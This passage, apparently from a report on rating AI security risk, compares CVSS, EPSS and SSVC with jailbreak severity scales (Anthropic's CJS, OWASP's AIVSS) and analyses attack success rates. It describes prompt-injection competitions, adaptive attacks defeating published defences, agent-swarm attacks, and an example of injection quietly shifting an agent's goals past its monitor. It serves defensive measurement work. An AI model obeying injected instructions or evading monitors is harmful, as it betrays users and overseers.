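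These figures also weaken Allodi and Massacci's conclusion. Attackers exploited 4.0% of the flaws scored 7.0 or more and 1.2% of the rest, so flaws with high scores were more likely to be exploited. But with more than half of all flaws scoring that high, the difference was too small to be useful.

EPSS looks only 30 days ahead. Mell and Spring proposed a companion measure for NIST in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025), which estimates the chance that attackers have *already* exploited a flaw. In its daily version, they divide each day's EPSS score by 30 to get a chance for that day alone, then apply the product formula for any success:

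1 − (1 − p₁/30)(1 − p₂/30)…(1 − pₙ/30)

The formula gives about 22% to a flaw that scores 2% every day for a year. It overstates the average for such flaws if attackers use a few of them constantly and ignore the rest, as with repeated attempts on unequal goals. Mell and Spring acknowledged that nobody yet knew the measure's margin of error and asked companies with attack data to help test it.

### Decision trees and the new federal deadlines

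Spring and his colleagues had meanwhile developed an alternative that avoids scores. In Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), an analyst answers the questions in a short decision tree, such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. Each path ends in an action, such as fixing the flaw immediately or at the next scheduled update. Nobody adds or multiplies the answers, so the objection to arithmetic on categories doesn't apply. Different kinds of organisation can also use different trees.

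CISA adopted this approach in Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which it issued on June 10, 2026. CISA (2026) bases deadlines on four factors: whether the affected system is open to the public internet, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack gives. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all sixteen combinations:

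| System and attack | Not known exploited, partial control | Not known exploited, total control | Known exploited, partial control | Known exploited, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not public, not automatable | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not public, automatable | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days + check |
| Public, not automatable | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + check |
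| Public, automatable | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days + check |

The "check" is a forensic examination to find out whether an attacker has already got in. "Total control" includes disclosure of everything on the system.

Heartbleed is in the catalogue, and attacks on it are easy to automate. If the leak counts as partial, an agency has three days to fix it on a public server and 14 days on an internal one. The deadline can therefore change even if the flaw doesn't. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that an agency can gain time by taking a system off the internet.

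CVSS isn't one of the four factors. Mascellino (2026) explains in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* that the directive revoked the 2019 order, and with it the requirement to prioritise by CVSS. The directive didn't ban CVSS, and CISA's stated objection was to relying on severity alone. In September, CISA also ended its weekly bulletin of flaws and their CVSS scores, as part of what it described as a move from severity to risk.

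The table shows that a flaw that meets only one of the four criteria may have a deadline of 14 days, 60 days or the next upgrade, depending on which criterion it meets. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* therefore isn't quite right to describe the deadlines as depending on how many criteria a flaw meets.

No system of adding points could produce this table. On a system closed to the public, a known exploited flaw has a 14-day deadline, while a flaw that lets attackers gain total control through an automated attack has 60 days. Known exploitation would therefore have to earn more points than automation and total control together. On a public system the order reverses, because the known exploited flaw still has 14 days but the other has 3. CISA evidently considers automation and total control more urgent when the system is public,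 but a sum would give them the same points on every system.

This could spare agencies a lot of urgent patching. CyberScoop reports that at one big agency only 1% of flaws fell under a three-day deadline, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade. It is less certain that agencies can meet the short deadlines. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, with a median time of 43 days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can patch in three days.

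Analysts may also disagree again, this time over how to answer the questions. In a post for runZero, a security company, Beardsley and a colleague ask whether a system counts as publicly exposed when someone discovers a flaw in the firewall that protects it. CISA publishes its own answers to the other three questions, so agencies should be consistent on those. Agencies had 180 days, until about December 7, 2026, to start meeting every deadline, and FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for its providers. It is too early to know whether agencies following the new rule suffer fewer break-ins.

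### What carries over to attack success rates

Attack success rates are probabilities, so evaluators can multiply them by other probabilities and get a meaningful result. The objection to arithmetic on categories therefore mostly does not apply to them, unless evaluators convert the rates to "low" and "high" or enter them in a scoring system modelled on CVSS.

Attack success rates are open to nearly the same confusion of severity with risk. A success rate, like a base score, describes what happens if someone attacks, and a buyer with no other information will sort products by it. In CVSS 4.0, FIRST addressed this by making the name show what the score includes, so a score based only on the flaw is a "CVSS-B" and one that also accounts for current threats is a "CVSS-BT". Evaluators could write "single-attempt success rate, no exposure data" wherever the number appears, not only in the methods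 section, which few people read.

Mell and colleagues compared CVSS scores with expert opinion and found a close match, while Allodi and Massacci compared them with real attacks and found almost no match. A combined rating for AI systems could likewise agree with every expert consulted and still fail to predict incidents. Checking it against incidents will be harder than it was for software, because reports of AI incidents are scarce, whereas FIRST had 3,852 exploited flaws from a single month.

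A decision table is attractive here, as in software, because it gives the user an action without combining everything into a number. But CISA's table would work badly for the office assistant. Anyone can send it email, and attackers can automate attacks through email and already succeed, so email would get a three-day deadline even if an attack gave only partial control. Suppose the connector accepts data only from partner firms, and nobody has yet succeeded through it or found a way to automate the attack. Even if an attack gave total control, the table would let the company leave the connector until the next upgrade, although it accounts for 98% of the expected loss. The table suits an agency with thousands of flaws and many opportunistic attackers, but it has no question about how many records an attack would expose, so the company would have to add one.

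The largest difference is that a software flaw is either present or absent, while a success rate measures how often an attack works. An administrator can look up whether a server runs a version of OpenSSL with Heartbleed, and installing the corrected version removes the flaw. No update removes a language model's vulnerability to prompt injection in this way. If the company wants a 14-day deadline for fixing a vector, it also has to decide what success rate counts as fixed, against which attacker and after how many attempts.

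Known exploitation is also weaker evidence of exposure for an AI system than for ordinary software. One confirmed attack on a software flaw normally means everyone with the same version is exposed, but a jailbreak that worked yesterday may fail today against the same model. SSVC can also make the more dangerous error of underrating an attack, because its definition of partial control includes attacks with only a small chance of taking over a system completely. That may be sensible for a software attack that crashes the target when it fails, but an attacker who fails against a language model can often try again, so a small chance per attempt is much less reassuring.

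## Severity scores made for AI systems

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to an AI model because of a jailbreak that the model's developer considered minor. The government and the developer had no agreed way to grade jailbreaks. Within weeks, Anthropic and several partners were drafting a scale modelled on CVSS. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of web security risks, was already working on a CVSS-based score for flaws in AI agents.

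### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

The model was Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which is very good at hacking. Within days of its release, according to CNAS, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, even inside the United States. This was the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model. The order came on June 12, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

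The administration attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic called the problem "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which it had seen only "verbal evidence". These descriptions cover who found the jailbreak, how many requests it works on, and how good the evidence was, but not how much an attacker would gain from it.

Anthropic then found that many less capable models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, could find and exploit the same vulnerabilities as in the reported demonstrations. If so, the demonstrations gave attackers little they didn't already have. But a technique demonstrated on an easy task may also work on a hard one, so this result can't show how far the jailbreak would have gone. The finding also came from Anthropic, the company with the most to lose from the restrictions.

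By June 30 the government had lifted the controls, and Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return. Amazon researchers had reported the jailbreak, and a new classifier blocked it in over 99% of cases, a result CAISI verified. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic promised some government partners earlier access to future models. Anthropic also announced that it was drafting a shared severity scale with Microsoft, Google and Amazon. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), the scale would focus on a jailbreak's impact and not just on whether one is possible.

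An attack success rate doesn't measure how much harm an attack does. Anthropic sets Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A trick that always gets a harmless request past them has a success rate of 100% and does no damage. A trick that works once in fifty tries could be far worse if it produces ransomware.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

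In early July Anthropic published a draft of the scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). A rater scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | They gain nothing new | It produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
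| Breadth | On how many targets and types of attack does it work? | One vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill turns the technique into a working attack? | The user needs a lot of skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

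The rater adds the four scores and converts the total into a level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, however, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, raters may raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has no quick fix, or if it has produced something dangerous in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.

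Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a common logging library that let attackers run their own code on a server. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, the month it became public, when (Anthropic assumes) no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that leads a model to find it is CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

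Unlike a CVSS base score, a CJS level therefore needs a date, and somebody has to revise it as tools improve. The level also depends on the choice of baseline. If three developers release equally capable models in the same month, a jailbreak of one gives attackers nothing that jailbreaks of the other two wouldn't, even if all three models are far ahead of earlier tools. Raters can avoid this problem by including in the baseline only what rival models will do without a jailbreak.

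The draft also puts most weight on whether a jailbreak helps experts, so one that lets thousands of novices do what experts already can might score low, even though it would increase the number of attackers. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes the test as also covering techniques that greatly reduce the expertise, time or money an attack needs, and under that description help for novices would count.

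Success rates affect the severity level only indirectly. In Anthropic's June outline, a jailbreak that needed many retries scored low on ease of weaponization, and one that worked on the first or second try scored high. The July draft instead defines that axis by human effort and skill, and a jailbreak that works 1% of the time takes little effort if a script does the retrying.

If officials had used CJS in June, the main question would have been whether the capability gain was zero. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak might have been CJS-0, while officials who believed it unlocked much more would have scored it higher. The scale could not have resolved this disagreement, but it would have given both sides a reason to test other models before anyone shut down the service.

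Other groups use similar criteria. CNAS proposes four axes, including whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a long conversation or an extended task by an agent. CJS has no separate axis for this. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* also counts how many models and developers a jailbreak affects. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a CVSS-style rating. It grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026). These closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes, so developers may be converging on common criteria.

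### Adding scores to get exponential levels

Anthropic intends each CJS level to be several times more serious than the one below. It may seem odd to get exponential levels by adding, but this is how logarithms work. Suppose harm is a product of four quantities:

harm = gain × breadth × ease × reach

If harm is the product of four factors, log(harm) is the sum of their logarithms. If each point on every axis triples the harm, a jailbreak that scores three points higher in total is 27 times as harmful, whichever axes the points come from.

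The method therefore works if the four quantities really do multiply and one point multiplies harm by the same factor on every axis. The second condition is hard to meet. Capability gain runs up to 4. Suppose the other axes do too, and totals from 1 to 16 divide into four levels of four points each. If each level is to be five times worse than the last, one point must multiply harm by the fourth root of five, or about 1.5. Going from 0 to 4 on discoverability would then multiply harm by only five. But a technique at 0 is kept secret by one trusted researcher, while anybody can copy a technique at 4 from a website, which could increase the number of users many thousands of times. If each point of discoverability instead multiplied harm by ten, each level would have to be 10,000 times worse than the last.

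Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic "in spirit", but the levels are safer to read as an ordering. A CJS-3 jailbreak is meant to be worse than a CJS-2 one, though nobody has measured how much worse.

The rule about zero gain makes sense because a sum, unlike a product, can be large even when one of its terms is zero. Without the rule, a useless trick that was broad, easy and public would total 12 points and be rated high. CVSS 3.1 has a similar rule, under which a flaw with no impact scores 0 however easy it is to exploit.

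But the rule can make the rating jump when the capability gain score rises from 0 to 1. With the same cut-offs, a jailbreak with the maximum score on the other three axes is CJS-0 if its capability gain is 0 and CJS-4 if it is 1. The size of the jump depends on the cut-offs, but the change from 0 to 1 always adds all the points from the other axes back to the total. A one-point change on an axis where the developer and the government disagreed in June could therefore move a jailbreak from the bottom of the scale to the top.

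High scores on some axes can also compensate for a low score on another. Suppose a secret jailbreak gives expert-level help with one attack, and scores 4 for gain, 0 for breadth, 1 for ease and 0 for discoverability, for a total of 5. A public trick that mainly helps beginners scores 1, 2, 4 and 4 on the same axes, for a total of 11. Ranking the public trick higher makes sense for deciding what to fix today, because people are probably using it already, but not for deciding which jailbreak would be worse if both were public. Raters can raise the level of the secret jailbreak, but the result then depends on their judgment rather than the sum.

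### OWASP's score for AI agents

CJS grades a jailbreak without regard to the product it is used in, whereas OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), now at version 0.8, scores a flaw in the context of a particular agent. The analyst starts with the flaw's CVSS 4.0 score, then raises it according to what the agent can do, because those abilities can increase the damage. For example, a database flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but much worse in an agent that can read the database and email its contents to a competitor.

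The analyst gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors and adds them up. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to shift the goals of a long-running online assistant little by little, so that it gives inaccurate answers without alerting the monitoring system. The CVSS score is only 2.1, because the attack is difficult and does little direct harm. The factors are as follows:

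| Factor | Question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Can the agent act without human approval? | 0.5 |
| Tools | How many powerful tools can it use? | 0 |
| Language | Do instructions in ordinary language control its actions? | 1 |
| Context | Does it base decisions on broad information about its surroundings? | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Does it behave differently on the same input? | 1 |
| Opacity | Is it hard to trace why it acted? | 1 |
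| Persistence | Does it remember things between sessions? | 1 |
| Identity | Can it take on other roles or permissions? | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Does it work with other agents? | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can it change its own goals, tools or code? | 1 |
| Total | | 6.5 |

The formula has two steps:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor total / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

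The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to, and 0.5 if there is no known exploit. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. For the online assistant, OWASP uses 0.97 and 1:

uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 = 7.1

The flaw's severity rating rises from low to high. OWASP sensibly concludes from such a large uplift that the company should restrict the agent instead of concentrating on the flaw. Removing the assistant's long-term memory and its ability to modify itself would lower the factor total to 4.5 and the score to 5.5.

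However, like the CVSS impact formula, this one combines ratings as if they were probabilities. Without mitigation, it is equivalent to

10 × [1 − (1 − CVSS/10)(1 − u)]

where u is the factor total divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier. OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal and that nobody should average them. Yet the formula itself adds and multiplies ordinal scores.

OWASP wants AIVSS to reflect how agents multiply the damage from a flaw, but the formula doesn't do this. A flaw that does no damage should still score 0, yet one with a CVSS score of 0 and a factor total of 6.5 would get 6.3. Flaws with high CVSS scores, meanwhile, have little room to rise. OWASP's example of tool misuse, in which an attacker gets an agent to infect internal systems, has a factor total of 9 but rises only from 9.4 to 9.9. Of the ten worked examples, three are critical under CVSS and seven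 under AIVSS. OWASP tells users to treat all scores within a band as equal, so a company with those ten flaws would have seven equal first priorities.

Small disagreements between analysts can also change the severity band. For the online assistant, OWASP gives full marks for self-modification because the attack changes the assistant's goals. But under the scoring guide, only agents that can alter tools or control flow, or write and run code, get full marks. An agent that can change only its own prompts and settings gets half. An analyst who gave the assistant half would get a score of 6.7, which is medium.

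Analysts may also count the same feature twice. OWASP asks them to include every system the agent can reach when they assess harm to other systems for the CVSS score. They then add more points for the agent's tools and its links to other agents.

AIVSS partly accounts for exploitation, which CVSS base scores leave out, but its threat multiplier affects only the uplift. The tool-misuse flaw therefore scores 9.9 if attackers are exploiting it and 9.7 if nobody has shown that it can work. For ordinary software, evidence of exploitation was a much better guide to what to fix than severity. OWASP argues that demonstrations and real attacks are nearly the same thing for AI agents, because many attacks are plain text that anyone can reuse. That is a good reason to set the multiplier for demonstrated attacks (0.97) close to the one for real attacks (1), but it doesn't justify giving exploitation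 so little weight when the CVSS score is high.

The mitigation factor gives too little credit for good safeguards in some cases and perhaps too much in others. The allow-list for the office assistant would cut the chance of a leak by a factor of ten, but AIVSS would lower the score by a third at most. Yet no flaw with "strong" mitigation can score above 6.7, so even the worst would be rated medium. OWASP calls the 0.67 factor provisional and plans to adjust it using data from companies that try the system.

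AIVSS adds little when a company compares flaws within one agent. If every flaw gets the same ten factors, threat multiplier and mitigation factor, the formula keeps the flaws in their CVSS order and only shrinks the gaps between their scores. With a factor total of 6.5 and a threat multiplier of 0.97, two vectors of the office assistant that were two points apart under CVSS would be about 0.7 apart under AIVSS. The factors help more when a company compares different agents, since the same flaw matters more in an agent that can act alone. OWASP is working on SSVC-style decision trees to turn the scores into actions.

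Two academic frameworks from 2025 combine other kinds of evidence. FRAME rates attacks on machine-learning systems with a formula that includes attack success rates from earlier research and how feasible each attack is in a particular deployment. These rates are measured, but an attack that succeeded 80% of the time against a laboratory model may do much better or worse against a company's own system. CORTEX starts from likelihood and impact, then adjusts for regulation, technical weaknesses and the setting in which the system operates. It draws on more than 1,200 reported incidents and uses simulation to show how uncertain inputs affect the final score, but simulation can't correct a scale whose steps have no fixed size.

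### Findings that work together

Suppose one jailbreak gets a model to break into a network, a second gets it to spread from machine to machine, and a third gets it to write ransomware. Each works on only one narrow task, so each scores low on breadth, but an attacker who has all three can carry out a whole attack.

Anthropic's draft leaves this to raters' judgment. They may raise a jailbreak's level if it links with other known ones and the combined risk is materially worse, but the draft has no rule for how far to raise it. It would be better to score the combination as a single finding, as FIRST recommends for chains of software flaws. The three jailbreaks together would score higher than any one of them on breadth and probably on capability gain. They might score lower on ease, because the attacker has to manage three techniques, and they would score no higher on discoverability than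 the one that is hardest to obtain.

Analysts can do the same with AIVSS. In another of OWASP's examples, an attacker's message passes through a customer-service agent and causes other agents further along to fail. OWASP scores the sequence as one flaw, with a CVSS score of 7.1 and an AIVSS score of 9.4. This works when the analyst already knows the sequence. If two teams report its parts separately, the parts will get two scores, and OWASP advises companies to treat each finding on its own.

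Jailbreaks that don't form a chain can still add up. Five unrelated CJS-2 jailbreaks are worse than one CJS-3 jailbreak if each CJS level is three times worse than the last, but only half as bad if each level is ten times worse. "Several times" could mean either, so a developer who has time to fix only the five or the one can't use the levels to choose between them.

An attacker can also use one company's model for the first step and another's for the second, so neither company would see the whole attack in its own reports. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency collect reports centrally and test each jailbreak against models from across the industry, which would make such combinations easier to find.

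### A shared vocabulary and who applies it

Resilient Cyber argues that people need a standard way to discuss severity when a security problem will never go away completely, which is a reason to use these scales that doesn't depend on their arithmetic. The article cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. If every model can be jailbroken eventually, a regulator needs to know how severe each jailbreak is, because knowing only that someone has jailbroken a model is useless. Anthropic likewise says that a common scale would let developers and governments discuss each jailbreak in consistent terms.

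This is a strong argument for the four axes but a weaker one for adding them up. Two people who give a jailbreak 0 and 3 for capability gain know what they disagree about and can run a test, but if they had only their overall ratings of CJS-0 and CJS-3, they would first have to work out why they differed. The separate scores therefore provide most of the benefit of a shared vocabulary, and a developer that publishes a level should publish them with it.

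People would probably also treat a single level as a measure of risk, as they did with CVSS scores. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak matters far more in an agent with access to a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot, and expects that most organisations won't adjust for such differences.

Developers also have an interest in low scores. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. According to Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute how severe they are, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer outsiders any concrete way to report jailbreaks.

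The CJS limits this problem by not letting raters lower a level once they have calculated it. But a developer that wants a low level can still give low scores on the axes, and a zero for capability gain is enough to end the process, so someone other than the developer should assign that score. CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency, which can test several developers' models, assess severity. Governments can also misjudge a jailbreak, so their scores should be as open to challenge as a developer's.

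Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body, such as OWASP, to maintain the scale, because people will doubt scores from a system that developers own, just as they doubt a software vendor's ratings of its own flaws. The article's author is a founding member of AIVSS and acknowledges the bias. The founding members also include representatives of Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, so a move to OWASP would reduce developers' influence but not remove it.

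The scale's maintainers could test it with little effort by repeating what Wunder and colleagues did for CVSS. Several raters, some from developers and some from outside, would independently score the same twenty jailbreaks, then score them again months later. If the developers' raters consistently gave lower scores for capability gain than the outside raters did, that would be direct evidence of the bias critics suspect.

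## Allowing for attacks that were not tried

Severity scales grade attacks that somebody has already found. A judgment about a whole system also has to allow for attacks that nobody has tried, and the office assistant's 11.2% chance of any success doesn't yet include them. Measured rates can differ from real ones because testers made too few attempts, real attackers are better than the testers, or nobody tested a particular vector. Repeating the same attacks on the same vectors reduces only the error from too few attempts.

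### Too few attempts

A test without a single success doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, then *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the limit is close to 3/n.

| Trials without a success | 95% upper limit | 3/n |
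|---|---|---|
| 14 | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 129 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

If the true rate were above the limit, a result this clean would occur less than one time in twenty.

The third row applies to Claude Opus 5 with safeguards on. No attack succeeded against it in 129 browser scenarios, which is compatible with a true success rate as high as 2.3%. The attacker had 10 attempts per scenario, and counting all 1,290 attempts as independent would lower that limit to 0.23%. But ten attempts at one scenario may all fail for the same reason, so the number of scenarios is the safer choice for *n*.

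Even the 2.3% holds only if the scenarios resemble independent draws from the attacks people will try, because the formula doesn't correct for differences between the tests and real attacks. Anthropic selected environments in which the model always saw the attack, which a real attacker can't count on. But the attacks came from professional red-teamers, and other attackers may have different ideas.

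Suppose the office assistant's developers repair the web-page vector, and 300 new attempts all fail. The upper limit on the success rate is now 1%. The rate was 2% before the repair, so the testers can conclude only that the repair at least halved it. To show a tenfold cut, they would need about 1,500 attempts without a success. Tests can also miss low rates entirely. Email's true rate is 0.5%, so 100 attempts would all fail 61% of the time.

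### Uncertainty in the combined figure

Chance pushes up the highest of several measured rates, as the example of ten equally secure vectors showed. If each vector has a true rate of 2%, the highest measured rate averages about 4.4% after 100 attempts per vector and about 2.7% after 1,000. The same effect makes the system with the lowest rate on a leaderboard look more secure than it is. The bias is small for the office assistant because the connector's 8% rate is far above the others.

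The union has its own margin of error. For independent vectors, where U is the union and nᵢ the number of attempts on each vector, the standard error is approximately

(1 − U) × √( Σ pᵢ / (nᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) )

If testers made 1,000 attempts on each of the office assistant's four vectors, the standard error is just under one percentage point, so the 95% interval is 11.2% ± 1.9. About 70% of the variance comes from the connector, so extra attempts there would narrow the interval most. A simpler method is to put the upper ends of the four separate intervals into the union formula. That gives an upper limit of 15.2% instead of 13.1%, which is too cautious because it assumes the testers underestimated all four vectors at once.

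When no attack succeeds on any vector, the standard error is zero and therefore useless, but an exact upper limit can still be calculated. With *n* attempts on every vector, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − U)^n, the same form as for a single vector, so the upper limit on the whole union is again about 3/n. Ten vectors with 100 failures each have a combined limit of 3%, whereas putting ten separate limits of 3% into the union formula would give 26%.

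### Attackers weaker than real ones

In a January 2025 test by CAISI, attacks developed for one model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%, which shows how large this gap can be. The test, described in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, used AgentDojo, an open-source framework that simulates four settings: an office workspace, travel booking, a Slack chat and banking. CAISI and red teamers from the UK's AISI developed the new attacks on a random subset of the workspace tasks and scored them on the rest, so an attack that worked only on the practice tasks would not have raised the measured success rate.

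The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that attackers don't need to know exactly how a company has set up its agent. A larger sample would not have revealed the problem. With 1,000 attempts, the estimated rate would have been a precise 11% ± 2, but it would still have covered only the old attack.

Published defences have the same weakness. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 of them with methods adapted to each. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

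| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a hidden dummy request and checks whether it still takes the same actions. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one who knew how it worked succeeded 95% of the time, so keeping the defence secret helped only a little. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the human participants in a contest collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69% for an automated search, though this compares hundreds of people with one program.

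Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Their success rates therefore apply to a determined attacker rather than someone sending mass emails.

Testers have to run the stronger attack, because they can't reliably estimate its success rate by multiplying a weaker attack's rate by some factor. The increase was about sevenfold in CAISI's test and nearly fiftyfold for MetaSecAlign, and multiplying a measured rate of zero still gives zero.

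Public competitions are one way to find stronger attackers. In spring 2025, AISI and Gray Swan invited people to attack 22 models in 44 scenarios, such as getting a shopping assistant to buy something it shouldn't. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by nearly 2,000 participants. More than 62,000 succeeded, and every model failed on every behaviour the organisers chose. Planting instructions in data that the agent read worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for asking the agent directly. When the organisers replayed the best attacks, one attempt was enough for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten were enough for nearly all on most models.

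Gray Swan (2025) published attack success rates for individual models, which ranged from 1.47% of attempts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. OpenAI's o3 ranked just ahead of its older o1, at 2.50% against 2.56%, but this order isn't meaningful because o3 faced only 13,958 attempts, which gives a margin of error of ±0.26 points. The organisers also added o3 near the end, when participants had weeks of practice, and this may have raised its rate in a way that the margin of error doesn't account for.

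### What newer models have changed

CAISI later helped analyse a second competition, summarised in its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. This time, most attacks had to do harm without leaving any sign of it in the agent's final reply. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model failed at least once, but the attack success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

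The paper's intervals, such as 4.68% to 4.96% for agents that use tools, are probably too narrow because the attempts were far from independent. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and near-copies of one attack worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

By 2026 the best models were hard for people to attack. In a week-long contest that Anthropic reported in June, 0.19% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, compared with 14.29% against the worst model. Anthropic also stopped using a benchmark built from the 2025 challenge, because its models had scored near the maximum for several releases.

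A Google DeepMind study from November, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), shows why such scores are weak evidence of safety. It used 16 copies of a model as attackers, in eight teams of two. The copies shared notes and could see the most successful attempts so far. In each of 100 scenarios, they tried to make another model call a tool unrelated to the user's task. The table gives the share of scenarios in which they succeeded.

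| Attacking model | Queries allowed | Against Gemini 3.8 Flash | Against Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 150 | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 23% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 66% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 90% | 34% |

The first three attackers scored zero against Gemini 4 Argon, though the paper elsewhere puts the third at just under 1%. Zero successes in 100 scenarios gives an upper limit of 3% on the success rate, but only for the attackers tested. The fourth attacker, using the same number of queries, succeeded in 13% of scenarios.

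Argon also gained more from extra queries than independent attempts would allow. Its success rate was 13% after 150 queries. Independent attempts could have raised that to at most about 26% after 320, but Argon reached 34%. Some of that gap may be chance, since there were only 100 scenarios, but the attackers were learning from one another as they went. Learning across scenarios helped even more. When the attackers started with no stored strategies but could save what worked for later scenarios, Argon's success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash after 150 queries rose from 66% to 95%. A test that makes the attacker start afresh in every scenario can therefore understate the danger.

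Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's external defences, and most of the actions they asked for were harmless, which gave a model less reason to be suspicious. The 34% is therefore not the rate for Gemini as customers use it. Still, newer models have made attackers stronger as well as defenders. When a company upgrades its assistant to a more robust model, attackers may be able to use that model too.

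Testers should therefore use the strongest human and automated attackers they can get, tell them how the defences work, and score them on tasks they haven't practised on. They should also say who the attackers were wherever they report the attack success rate.

Real attackers can also be weaker than testers. In the second competition, participants could see the agent's conversation and the exact action they had to trigger, which outsiders normally can't. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single exchange. For the office assistant, the 0.5% rate for email is probably too high for crude mass messages, and the 8% rate for the connector may be too low for a well-prepared attacker.

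### Vectors that nobody tested

The company can find untested vectors by listing everything the assistant reads and everything an attacker might want from it. It then compares the list with a published catalogue of threats and marks each combination of input and goal as "tested", "not applicable" or "not tested", with a reason.

CAISI similarly added tasks for three attacker goals that AgentDojo did not cover: running a hostile program on the user's computer, stealing data in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails. The agent frequently followed the malicious instructions in all three.

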